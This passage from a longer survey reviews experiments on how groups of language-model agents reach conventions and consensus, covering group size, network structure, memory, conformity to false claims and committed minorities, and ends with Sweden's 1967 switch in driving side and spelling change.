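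Lewis's definition of a convention gives a different answer for some of the large groups. He asks whether everyone would want to conform to a rival practice if it were already in force, even if the group could not have reached it by itself. Flint and colleagues found that, for some models and word pairs, both unanimous states are stable. A large group that already agreed on the losing word would keep using it, so its members do follow the word because the others do. Anagnou and Salge do not count such a state, because a group that starts without a convention never reaches it.

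If only one word is stable, the group does not have a convention on either view. When Llama-3.1 groups abandon Q for M, every agent has a reason to stay with Q because the others use it, so the others' behavior cannot be the main reason the agents use M.

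## Experiments with language models: ability and group size

An agent in the matching game learns about its group from only a few meetings, so it may be slow to agree because it has seen so little. De Marzo and colleagues instead showed each agent what every other member supported. Groups of some models still failed to agree, and more capable models could agree in larger groups.

Agents chose between two letters, k and z, and each group started evenly split. At each step, one randomly chosen agent read a list of its "friends", each with a random name and a letter, and replied with the letter it chose to support. It did not see its own current letter, had no memory of earlier turns and received no reward for matching. The researchers avoided meaningful options because the models were strongly biased toward "yes" over "no". They also swapped the two letters at random to cancel any smaller bias.

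In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agents agreed unanimously within ten rounds in all 20 runs. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku agents never did, and Llama 3 70B agents came close to unanimity but did not reach it. A single group of 150 Llama 3 70B agents also had ten rounds to agree. When it failed, it split into subgroups by the letter each agent supported, and each subgroup tried again. The subgroups kept splitting until they were small. A subgroup of 25 agents agreed quickly.

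### How large a group can agree

To explain why the models differed, the researchers fitted the noisy-best-response curve to how often an agent chose a letter at each possible split of the group. The curve fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, because that model sometimes went against a small majority. The game has no payoffs, so β measures only how reliably an agent follows the more common letter. GPT-4 Turbo groups took about as long to agree as the theory predicts for a β of 3.75. An agent with that β follows a 60–40 majority 82 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for an agent with a β of 1.

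For most models, β fell as the group grew and the list got longer, while the β that a group of N agents needs to reach unanimity quickly rises as about (ln N)/2. The two values meet at the *critical group size*, beyond which a group of that model no longer reaches consensus in any practical time. This size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the required value at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and much more capable ones have since replaced them.

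At the border, about 96 per cent of the agents in a group of 30 Llama agents still support the same letter at any moment, so the group fails only because the test requires unanimity. Disagreement becomes serious in much larger groups, where β can fall below 1.

The critical group size grew roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from mathematics to history. Five other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. The amount of text a model can take in at once predicted β less well, with a correlation of 0.49 across ten models. But the curve for group size is based on at most eight models, which differ in many ways besides their scores, so it cannot show which feature of the better models led to the larger critical size.

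### The comparison with people

De Marzo and colleagues also plotted humans on the graph, with a critical group size of about 200, and concluded that the best models can coordinate in larger groups than humans can. The figure comes from the work of the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who found that primates with a relatively larger neocortex live in larger groups. *Dunbar's number* is an estimate of how many personal relationships one person can maintain.

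That is a different quantity from the number of people who can agree on a letter. An agent in this experiment only has to read a list. It has no relationships, because the names are random and it remembers nobody. People can also settle on a convention with others they barely know, as the 96 strangers did in Centola and Baronchelli's fully mixed group. A fair comparison would show people the same lists and measure their β, which De Marzo and colleagues did not do.

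### Whether the models can count

β might fall as groups grow because agents give less weight to the majority in a large group, or because they have trouble telling which letter is ahead in a long list. De Marzo and colleagues tested the second explanation by asking models which of two letters appeared more often in a sequence, where each letter made up 40 to 60 per cent of the total. With 501 letters, GPT-4o was right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for 51 letters. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which hardly follows majorities in the group game, was right 80 per cent of the time.

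By a rough calculation, an agent that followed the majority as often as GPT-4o picked the right letter would have a β of about 6.5. That is twice what a group of 500 needs to reach unanimity quickly, but GPT-4o groups had trouble agreeing at 80 agents. The researchers concluded that the social setting caused the decline, not poor counting.

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, reached a different conclusion by changing the group game itself. Itkin kept the original prompt but added the tally, so agents no longer had to count from the list how many others supported each letter. GPT-4o's β then stopped falling as groups grew. Without the tally, agents had always followed a 75–25 majority, however long the list, and had trouble only with narrow majorities. Itkin concludes that the limit comes from the difficulty of turning a long list into a count.

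The tally also made the prompt longer and might have drawn attention to the majority, and Itkin did not control for these effects separately. But when Itkin asked GPT-4o only which letter was more common, β again stayed flat. This fits the earlier counting test, and the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. GPT-4o could identify the majority in a long list when asked to, but did so less reliably when asked which letter it wanted to support, and counting the letters in code would have removed the limit.

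Of the six models Itkin tested, the two newest reasoning models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, showed no decline in β. The table compares the two sets of results.

| Model | β as groups grow | Critical size in the original study | Critical size according to Itkin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B (3 in the original, 3.3 in Itkin) | falls | 30 | about 1,600 |
| GPT-4o | falls | 80 | about 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | falls slowly | 1,000 | about 1,600 |
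| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | still high at 1,000 agents | above 1,000 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | steady at about 1.9 | not tested | none |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 | steady, at the top of the scale | not tested | none |

The last two columns define critical size differently. Itkin's critical size is where β drops to 1 and lasting majorities disappear, while the original critical size is where unanimity becomes impractical. With DeepSeek's β of 1.9, about 97 per cent of a group of any size can stay on one letter, so Itkin finds no limit. By the original definition, the limit would be about 45 agents.

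Itkin also quotes a critical size of about 50 for Llama 3 70B, but the 2025 version of the original gives 30. Itkin lists GPT-4o as unreported, although the original gives 80. Itkin's method overestimates β in small groups, and Itkin does not claim to match the original values. The contrast between models whose β falls and models whose β does not is more dependable.

Models do not seem to need long reasoning to avoid the decline. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues ran a similar game with reasoning switched off or at its minimum. As group size increased from 20 to 500, β stayed about the same or rose slightly for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini. The newer models may not be the only reason, because the prompt also described the other members as AI agents instead of friends, and the options were real opinions.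 In each of three model families, the larger model followed the majority more closely than the smaller one, though the gap was large in only one family.

### Stuck on the option they like less

The real opinions in that experiment matter because models lean towards some of them. The researchers added the lean to the curve as a number h, so that an agent supports the first option with probability

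½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

An h of 0.2 means that an agent in an evenly split group behaves as if 60 per cent supported the option it prefers. Suppose that all members of a group have this preference but start on the other option. If β is 1.5, the group moves to the option its members prefer, but if β is 2, it stays with the other one, which about 94 per cent still support.

Gemma 3 27B groups behaved this way when choosing between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split always moved to self-identification, but when 90 per cent of agents started on biological sex classification, nearly all the groups stayed there. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", Gemma's lean was strong enough to bring every group to renewable energy from any starting split. The researchers calculated that groups could get stuck on the less favored option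 for more than 60 per cent of the 100 opinion pairs with Gemma and about 30 per cent with GPT-5 mini.

A temporary push can have a lasting effect in such cases. The researchers added 35 committed agents to a group of 50 on the gender question and later removed them, and the group kept its new opinion. On the energy question, even 225 committed agents had no lasting effect. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models become more capable and follow majorities more closely. That prediction applies to agents who see what others support but not why.

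Agents who exchange reasons can sometimes overturn a wrong majority. In *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026), groups of 32 agents based on four small models discussed mathematics questions and political statements for eight rounds. Each message gave the agent's position and one reason for it. Most groups settled before the eighth round. On the mathematics questions, initially wrong majorities switched to the correct answer more often than initially correct majorities switched to a wrong one. In the paper's fitted model, agents with the correct answer influence the others more strongly. On the political statements, which had no correct answer, the groups often drifted towards the political right.

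### Agreeing on a number

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) used a harder task than choosing between two letters. Unlike in the two-letter experiments, agents also had to recognise when they had agreed. Each agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, it sent all the others a number and a short justification, then voted to stop or continue. The run ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded only if all the agents then held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

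In these runs, no agent had a reason to prefer any number or was trying to prevent agreement, but only 41.6 per cent of runs succeeded. Most of the failed runs ran out of time. Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion *parameters* (the adjustable numbers inside a model), succeeded in 67.4 per cent of runs, and Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion, succeeded in 15.8 per cent. Success also fell with group size, from 46.6 per cent with four agents to 33.3 per cent with 16.

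A very simple program would have solved the task. If every agent adopted the lowest number proposed, they would all hold the same number by the second round. Adopting the highest number would work equally well, so the agents first had to agree on a rule. They were advised to look at what most agents were proposing, which is little help when all the numbers are different.

Warning agents about possible sabotage made agreement harder. Some prompts said that the group might contain *Byzantine* agents, which try to prevent agreement. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 59.1 per cent of runs with the warning. Without it, the model succeeded in 75.4 per cent and took half as long, although neither condition included any Byzantine agents. Success fell further when one to four Byzantine agents were added to eight honest ones. They mostly kept the group from finishing and rarely led it to an invalid result.

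Comparing two sizes of one model isolates ability better than comparing models from different companies, and the gap here is large. But the experiment used only one pair of models, both small by current standards, and one kind of saboteur, so it does not show how the strongest models of 2026 would do.

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tests whether a classical theorem from computer science helps language model agents reach agreement. The theorem shows that when everyone can send messages to everyone, a procedure that guarantees agreement despite B saboteurs exists only if the group has at least 3B + 1 members. With 15 honest agents, such a procedure can handle up to seven saboteurs. Agents based on Llama 3.2 3B, a model with only 3 billion parameters, often failed to agree with far fewer saboteurs. The theorem shows only that a suitable procedure exists, and agents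 following a prompt may not find it.

The remedy was a filter that sorted the proposed numbers and removed the B highest and B lowest before each agent saw them. With two saboteurs, groups agreed in one of ten runs without the filter and in all ten with it. Giving unfiltered groups more rounds did not reliably help.

Even with no saboteurs, a filter set to expect six raised success from six runs in ten to ten in ten. With 15 agents, removing six numbers from each end leaves only the two or three in the middle, so every agent was looking at nearly the same small set, which in effect gave them a shared rule. The saboteurs in the experiment pushed towards the ends of the scale, where the filter removes numbers, so it would be less reliable against cleverer ones. On a network where agents heard only some of the others, the filter made little difference, since most groups already agreed without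 it.

Without saboteurs or a filter, these 3-billion-parameter agents agreed in 60 to 90 per cent of runs, far more often than the Qwen3-8B agents. Their game was easier because it had no vote to stop and did not require them to end on a starting number. They were also instructed to move towards the bulk of the proposals. Task design can evidently outweigh a difference in model size.

Larger groups also do worse when agents have to combine different pieces of information. *Silo-Bench* (2026) compares teams of 2 to 100 agents with a single agent on the same tasks. Teams of two succeeded 15 to 49 per cent less often than the single agent, and teams of 50 succeeded 80 to 100 per cent less often on the harder tasks. These gaps reflect failures to share information as well as failures to agree, so they are weaker evidence about consensus than the results of the number game.

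### When everyone makes the same choice

In all these games, matching the others is either the goal or harmless. When agents share a resource that cannot serve all of them at once, they do better by making different choices. Copies of one model may find this hard. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of a model played games without communicating, after being told that they shared an identity. When success required the same choice, pairs of copies mostly did better than a Nash equilibrium would predict. When it required different choices, pairs of copies of models with public weights did worse than that prediction. Larger models were not reliably better at these games.

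Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven small devices that share a limited resource, much as electric cars might share a few charging points. In each round, every device decides whether to try for a place. If there are enough places for all the devices that try, those devices gain a point and the rest lose one. If too many try, the system overloads, and the devices that held back gain the point instead.

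Each device ran a tiny language model, such as GPT-2, which read the demand in recent rounds and forecast the next. The device then followed that forecast or went against it, to a degree set by a number called its disposition. Johnson made the groups more sophisticated in steps, starting with devices that flipped coins. More elaborate groups used different models, adjusted their dispositions by learning, or also formed factions with similar devices.

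With few places, the coin-flippers overloaded the system least. If there is one place for seven devices and each tries with probability one-seventh, more than one tries in about 26 per cent of rounds. The most elaborate groups overloaded the system in 91.5 per cent of rounds. The order reversed once there were places for about half the devices. With five places, coin-flippers who aim to fill them all exceed the limit in about 36 per cent of rounds, while the elaborate groups almost never did.

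Devices that respond to the same history in the same way tend to act together, so demand swings more widely than it would if each device flipped a coin. The elaborate groups usually split into two opposing factions of three, with one device left over. A faction of three overloads two places whenever it acts, but fits easily into four. The factions still did less damage than one herd of seven would have, so under scarcity the groups that formed them overloaded the system less than otherwise similar groups that did not. Some devices benefited greatly from scarcity. When there was one place, those that followed their forecasts won 84 per cent of the time.

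Johnson's title refers to intelligence, but the models stayed tiny and only the system around them changed. The comparison also favors the coin-flippers, because their probability of trying was the number of places divided by the number of devices, and a real device would have to know both numbers. When places were abundant, groups with factions had low overload, but usually only three or four devices tried, so places went unused.

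In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) tested larger models in a similar game with three or four agents and one or two places. These models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the system in 72.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 53.8 per cent for smaller models from the same companies. Agents choosing by coin flip would have overloaded it in 26 to 31 per cent. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that other conditions varied between the runs, so the difference between model sizes is suggestive at best.

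Models from late 2026 make the same kind of mistake. In an experiment from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), nine agents each had one job to finish and one round left. Server A could process six jobs and server B two. An outdated report listed A as out of service, but every agent also saw a record showing that A had just processed a job. Seven requests to A and two to B would finish eight jobs. Agents based on GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent all or nearly all their requests to A and finished about six jobs.

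Choosing A was reasonable given the evidence, but all nine agents choosing it was not an equilibrium. An agent that expects the other eight to choose A has a six-in-nine chance of success there and is certain to succeed at B. Sol and Opus had time to reason about this and still overcrowded A. Haiku agents all still chose A when told that nine of them remained. The agents received identical prompts and could not see one another's choices, so the best they could do was to each choose A with probability 0.74, which finishes 7.4 jobs on average.

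Sol groups did better when the researchers gave each agent a different random number between 0 and 1, without explaining what it was for. Every Sol agent with a number below 0.7 avoided B, and two-thirds of those with higher numbers chose it. Groups then finished an average of 7.5 jobs instead of six. Without the numbers, agents based on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had crowded the smaller server instead, and the numbers improved their results too. Haiku and Luna agents still chose A almost unanimously.

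The numbers helped only when they differed within a group. When all nine Sol agents received the same number, they still tended to move together, and groups finished 5.1 jobs, fewer than with no number. Yet the overall share of requests to each server was almost the same as when the numbers differed.

Crowding does no harm if the chosen server has room. Ezaki and colleagues repeated the test with six jobs waiting instead of nine, and when the Haiku agents all chose A again, every job was finished.

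## Experiments with language models: networks and memory

In most of the language-model groups described so far, any agent could meet or read any other. When agents hear only their neighbours, averaging theory uses the second eigenvalue to predict how long disagreement takes to halve, and the starting opinions, weighted by each agent's influence, to predict the opinion the group settles on. For language models, the first prediction has been much more accurate than the second.

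### The expected speed and an unexpected result

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, placed 20 agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash in a network. The agents discussed one of eight topics, such as Bitcoin, veganism or remote work, for 80 rounds. Each began for, against or neutral. In every round, each agent read its own last statement and those of its neighbours, then wrote a new one. The prompt told "self-confident" agents to give their own previous opinion a weight of 80 per cent and "open-minded" agents a weight of 60 per cent. A second language model scored each statement, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (for).

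Disagreement fell exponentially. In the Bitcoin discussions, the standard deviation of the scores dropped from about 0.4 to about 0.1. Across 110 runs with different networks and weights, the time disagreement took to halve closely matched the half-life formula. For a fully connected group of 20 in which half the agents are self-confident, the formula gives about three rounds. For the same agents in a ring, where each hears two neighbours, it gives between 35 and 70 rounds.

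The researchers wrote the weights into the prompts, so the match also depends on how well Gemini follows instructions. When they left the weights out, groups ended with twice as much disagreement.

Averaging theory correctly predicted agents' final opinion (for, neutral or against) in 32 per cent of cases, no better than guessing, which gets 33 per cent right. In 150 further runs, groups started with a large majority on one side. Groups that began mostly against Bitcoin stayed against it, while groups that began mostly in favour could turn against it. Groups discussing veganism leaned towards approval.

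### Opinions outside the range

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured single exchanges. A model received a claim and a chat history in which it had already given its confidence, say 20 per cent. It then received another participant's estimate, say 50 per cent, and gave a new one. Dhayalkar combined seven starting positions, seven peer estimates, four ways of wording the peer's message and 45 claims, plus control cases with no peer, and ran the whole set on eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, for a total of 73,080 exchanges.

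The weight that a model gives its peer is

(new estimate − old estimate)/(peer's estimate − old estimate).

| Old estimate | Peer's estimate | New estimate | Weight on the peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 35% | 0.5 |
| 20% | 50% | 65% | 1.5 |
| 20% | 50% | 11% | −0.3 |

Averaging allows only weights from 0 to 1, as in the first row. The models landed outside the range of the two opinions in 22 to 68 per cent of exchanges, depending on the model. Part of this was not caused by the peer, because models also changed their estimates when Dhayalkar only asked them to reconsider. Counting only moves against this drift leaves 4 to 38 per cent. When the two opinions were at least 30 points apart, the models moved away from the peer in 5 to 24 per cent of exchanges.

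Dhayalkar also tested real groups of 12 agents. Averaging never widens the gap between the highest and lowest opinion, but in these groups the gap grew in 6 to 26 per cent of rounds.

To study larger groups, Dhayalkar turned each model's measured responses into a function and simulated 10,000 agents on 27 networks. Each agent heard one random neighbour per round for 30 rounds. Network connectivity explained almost none of the variation in where the groups ended up.

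### Why the two studies do not conflict

Yazici and colleagues found that the network predicts how fast agents converge, while Dhayalkar found that it does not predict where they end up. Dhayalkar did not measure how long agreement took, so the title's claim that topology does not matter goes further than the evidence. The two studies also use λ2 for different quantities. In better-connected networks, Dhayalkar's λ2, which depends only on the links, is larger, while Yazici and colleagues' λ2, which also depends on the weights, is smaller.

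Averaging theory does not predict that connectivity decides the final opinion either, because agents with equal influence settle on their starting average on any connected network. The stronger evidence against the theory is that the starting average often had little effect on the final opinion. In Dhayalkar's simulations, groups based on the two smallest models reached the same final average whether they started at 30 per cent or 70 per cent. With four of the other models, a ten-point difference at the start shrank to between two and five points by the end.

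Both results would follow if agents average their neighbours' opinions and also share a pull towards one opinion. Suppose the three agents who start at 0, 30 and 90 average as before, but also move a tenth of the way towards 80 after each round. The pull acts on all of them in the same way, so it does not keep them apart. After three rounds they are within about one point of each other, near 51, whereas without the pull they would have met at 40. After 20 rounds they still agree, but near 75.

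Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, tested this idea on groups of 30 agents, based on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3, that argued about climate change, vaccines or gun control. Adding a shared pull to the averaging model reduced its error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88 per cent. Adding stubbornness, or a preference for like-minded neighbours, made little difference. In the fitted models, the pull moved agents 17 to 37 per cent of the way to the favoured opinion at each step. The neighbours' weight was at most 4 per cent for Llama 3.1 but reached 17 per cent for Qwen3.

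A pull that strong would halve disagreement within about four steps on any network, often within two, so the network would have little effect on speed. The pull on Yazici and colleagues' Gemini agents was therefore probably weaker. Probine and colleagues caution that the pull they measured may come partly from the prompts or from the program that scored the messages.

How much agents follow their neighbours rather than their own lean varies from model to model. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), plain averaging described groups of Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek V3 agents well but groups of Mistral Large agents poorly. In De Nobili's *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents on a square grid answered yes or no after seeing the answers of their four nearest neighbours. In the models tested, the agents' own lean had much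 more effect than their neighbours did.

### Agreeing on something false

A shared pull is harmless when no answer is better than another, but it can lead a group to a false belief. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), seven agents who could all read one another considered the false claim that spiders run towards people for protection when they sense danger. They disagreed at first, but by the third round all seven accepted it.

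Dhayalkar's simulated groups discussed two false claims, that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and that people use only 10 per cent of their brains. Groups based on four of the eight models came to believe them. The table also shows how far one exchange moved the average of two agents' estimates, in percentage points, over 15 true and 15 false claims.

| Model | Parameters | Shift on true claims | Shift on false claims | Simulated groups believed the two false claims |
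|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | +23 | +25 | yes |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | +10 | +10 | yes |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 0 | −7 | no |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | +7 | −3 | mostly (83% of runs) |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | +10 | −2 | mostly (88% of runs) |
| Mistral | 7 billion | +5 | −8 | no |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | +19 | −9 | no |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | +11 | −4 | no |

The two smallest models became more confident in any claim they discussed, true or false. Among the others, larger models did not always do better. Real groups of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model ended at 73 per cent confidence in the false claims, while the 3-billion version avoided this error. But it did so by tending to lower its confidence in everything rather than by knowing more, and its real groups of 12 also ended up doubting that water expands when it freezes. Llama 3.1 did best, with its real groups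 ending at 14 per cent confidence in the false claims.

Two false claims are too few to rank the models. On average, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and Gemma 3 lowered their confidence slightly in exchanges about false claims, so their groups might have rejected two other false claims.

A committed minority had surprisingly little effect on the group's average confidence. Dhayalkar fixed up to a tenth of the agents at 95 per cent confidence, which moved the final average by at most 15 percentage points. If the other agents had started at 50 per cent and moved halfway towards whoever they heard, 30 rounds would have brought them to about 85 per cent. The committed agents mainly prevented agreement. All the Llama groups reached consensus without committed agents, but none did when a tenth of the group was committed.

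Wording affected some models more than this minority did. Groups based on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model ended at 30 per cent confidence on average when messages sounded certain and 61 per cent when they sounded hesitant, although the numbers in the messages followed the same rule. A fixed table of weights cannot represent this effect, and *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) lists verbosity and persuasiveness among the other factors such a table omits.

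Dhayalkar's models are all small, but much stronger ones can have a related problem. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) measures how opinions change when models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, put them into words. The GPT models exaggerated opinions in both directions, while Claude did so mainly on the negative side. When agents averaged their opinions, one-sided distortions like Claude's built up over the rounds into a confident but wrong consensus. Agents that stayed anchored to their starting opinions finished much closer to the correct value. Stubbornness, which prevents full agreement in averaging theory, can therefore keep a group from drifting together in the wrong direction.

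Representing an opinion as one number also leaves out the reasons behind it. Two agents can both be 70 per cent confident, one because of evidence and the other because its neighbours were. In an experiment by El and colleagues, agents exchanged reasons about mathematics questions and overturned wrong majorities more often than correct ones.

### When fewer neighbours help

In the naming game, agents settle on words instead of numbers, and the network affects both whether they agree and how fast. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 1,000 to 100,000 agents choosing between two words. They reused the probabilities that Flint and colleagues had extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. Each group was either fully mixed or connected by one of three sparse networks. A run counted as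 consensus once more than 98 per cent of recent encounters succeeded.

For every model except Llama, groups agreed fastest when fully mixed and slowest on a random network where each agent had four neighbours. In groups of 10,000 QwQ agents, the sparse network took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long as a mixed group, depending on the word pair, with the largest slowdown for "she" and "he". With 16 neighbours each, no pair took more than 1.8 times as long, and with 256 neighbours the difference was at most 5 per cent. Llama followed no consistent order, and three of its word pairs settled fastest on the sparsest network.

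Large groups of Llama agents that mix freely never settle between "young" and "old", but every run reached consensus on a sparse network where each agent had four neighbours. This typically took 64 to 79 rounds, even as the group grew from 1,000 to 100,000 agents. A second sparse network, where most agents had four or five neighbours, also always produced consensus, though more slowly. A third, where a few hubs had up to 100 links, almost never did. Groups choosing between "less" and "more" stayed split in nearly every case.

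To find out why, Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the links before every interaction, so that agents kept the same number of links but changed neighbours. Consensus on "young" or "old" then disappeared. Agents that keep meeting the same few partners can settle on a word with them, and their memories fill up with that word, but memories stay mixed when partners keep changing.

For most other word pairs, keeping the same neighbours slowed agreement. Among the groups that reached agreement with both fixed and reshuffled links, reshuffling cut the time by 14 per cent at the median, and by 45 per cent in the ten slowest cases. Fixed neighbours sustain local agreements, which the group later has to undo if neighbourhoods have settled on different words. Centola and Baronchelli's players stalled on random networks for this reason, whereas the language models' biases towards particular words can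 help the whole group settle on one.

The network changed which word won in only two of the 42 combinations of model and words that always reached consensus, both with GPT-4o. In mixed groups of 10,000, "she" always beat "he", but on the sparsest network "he" won 95 per cent of the time.

### Committed agents on hubs

The position of a committed minority can matter as much as its size. Passaro and colleagues let groups of 10,000 agents settle on a word, then placed agents committed to the other word in the best-connected, random or least-connected positions. The table gives the median critical mass on the most uneven network. The last column is a rough calculation of how many of the other agents' encounters would be with a committed agent.

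| Position of the committed agents | Critical mass | Share of encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 3% | about 16% |
| Random | 16% | 16% |
| Fewest links | 35% | about 17% |

An agent with many links takes part in more encounters, so a few committed hubs are heard as often as a much larger number of poorly connected agents. The similar figures in the last column suggest that the uncommitted agents respond to how often they meet the new word, regardless of who says it. On a more even network, position mattered less, and the three medians were 6, 13 and 15 per cent.

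Conventions varied widely around these medians. Three of QwQ's held until at least 95 per cent of the group was committed to the alternative, while some of Llama's were overturned by between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000. Sparse networks made conventions easier to overturn for some models but not for others. Overturning the word that Phi-4 groups prefer took a randomly placed minority of 29 per cent in a mixed group but only 13 per cent in the sparsest network. For Llama, it took 24 per cent in a mixed group and 31 per cent in the sparsest network.

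### Responses measured once

Dhayalkar and Passaro and colleagues measured how a model responds and then simulated large groups without calling the model again. This works only if the model would respond the same way inside the network. Baumann and Starnini (2026) checked this on a different task in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*. Their agents, based on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, decided whether to share a political post. The prompt stated how many accounts the agent followed and how many of those had shared the post.

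When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1 per cent of the time, but when 20 of 100 had, it shared the post 20 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. Simulations that used only the fraction of contacts who had shared a post misjudged its final reach, with an average error of 17 to 38 per cent of the whole group on the most uneven network. Simulations that used the response measured for each number of contacts closely matched groups in which the model made every decision.

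Passaro and colleagues' agents know only their last five encounters, and the extracted probabilities cover every possible memory of those encounters. The results could change if agents also knew how many contacts they had. Dhayalkar's measured responses have a more immediate limitation, because each covers only one message from one peer. Yazici and colleagues' agents read all their neighbours at once, which may be another reason the network mattered more in their experiment.

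### How much to remember

Passaro and colleagues kept memory at five encounters. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, varied memory length, which is one of the measures of ability in this field. Their Gemini 2.0 Flash agents played the matching game with ten letters and remembered the last two, five or ten encounters. Each group had 16 agents, each with three fixed neighbours, and each of the 432 runs lasted 1,600 interactions.

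The researchers used eight networks. They called four decentralized, because short paths connected all the agents and few neighbours were linked to each other. The other four, which they called centralized, had longer paths and tighter clusters, though no agent had more links than any other. A group counted as settled once the number of letters in use stayed within half a letter of its final average, even if the agents were still using more than one letter.

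| Encounters remembered | Interactions to settle, decentralized | Interactions to settle, centralized |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 419 | 926 |
| 5 | 482 | 284 |
| 10 | 615 | 190 |

Longer memory slowed settling on decentralized networks and sped it up on centralized ones. But the groups that settled faster had split into clusters using different letters. On both kinds of network, longer memory left more letters in use at the end. The success rate of paired encounters can hide this, since 89 per cent of late encounters succeeded on centralized networks when agents remembered ten encounters.

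Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared the agents' choices with two simple rules. Under *fictitious play*, which goes back to a 1951 paper by George Brown, an agent expects partners to keep choosing each letter as often as they have in its memory, and picks the letter with the highest expected payoff. With three Ms among the last five partners, the matching game's payoff formula gives 40 points for M. Under *reinforcement learning*, an agent favours the letters that have earned it the most so far.

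Fictitious play and reinforcement learning can lead to different choices. Suppose an agent remembers saying P and then M, and hearing Y both times. Under fictitious play, it would choose Y. Under reinforcement learning, it would avoid P and M, which both lost points, but would have no reason to prefer Y to the seven other letters it has not tried. Fictitious play described the agents' choices better at every memory length, and its advantage was largest when agents remembered only two encounters.

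This rule helps explain the effects of memory, because an agent with a longer memory must encounter a new letter more times before it switches. On a decentralized network, long memories therefore prolong disagreement, because agents within a cluster keep getting the same letter from the same neighbours. Agents that bridged separate parts of a network matched less often than the others on all eight networks, and this was worse with memories of five or ten encounters than with a memory of two.

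The experiment used only one model, Gemini. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave 240 of the agents' memories to two other models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini in 95 per cent of cases and GPT-4o mini in 94 per cent. They did not rerun the groups with these models, and small differences in individual choices can add up, as the collective biases in Ashery and colleagues' groups show. The agents also had to answer with only a letter, and Mehdizadeh and Hilbert suggest that agents allowed to reason first might overcome the inertia of a long memory.

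## Observation outside the laboratory

Until 1967 Swedes drove on the left, although there were strong reasons to drive on the right. Norway and Finland drove on the right, and about five million vehicles crossed those borders every year. More than 90 per cent of Swedes drove cars with the steering wheel on the left, which gave them a poor view when they pulled out to overtake on narrow roads and led to many head-on collisions. But a driver who switched to the right alone would have driven into oncoming traffic, so driving on the left was an equilibrium. The time it takes for chance deviations to overturn an equilibrium grows so fast with the size of a mixed group that they would practically never have ended this one.

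Sweden's government ended left-hand driving at five in the morning on 3 September 1967, when all traffic moved to the right. Accidents fell at first. Like a promise in the matching game, such an order needs little enforcement once it takes effect, because each driver wants to be on the same side as the others.

Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in a day, after years of deciding whether to do so. In a 1955 referendum, about 83 per cent of voters chose to stay on the left, and parliament approved the change only in 1963. Iceland's parliament asked for a study of the same change in 1964, and Icelanders switched one morning in May 1968. Convergence therefore took hours if measured from the order to switch, or years if measured from the proposal.

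### How spellings change

A country has to change the side of the road it drives on all at once, because a mixture of left and right is worse than either. Writers can change a spelling one at a time, because mixed spellings do little harm. A reader who knows *cuando*, the Spanish word for "when", also understands the older *quando*.

*The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language* (Amato, Lacasa and colleagues, 2018) tracks 2,541 changes in English and Spanish through about five million books published between 1800 and 2008. The Royal Spanish Academy, the language's official authority, ordered 23 of the new spellings in four reforms. Dictionaries, starting with Noah Webster's, promoted 900 American spellings such as *center* but could not impose them. No authority backed the remaining changes. Most concern the Spanish past subjunctive, which has two equivalent endings,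 *-se* and *-ra*.

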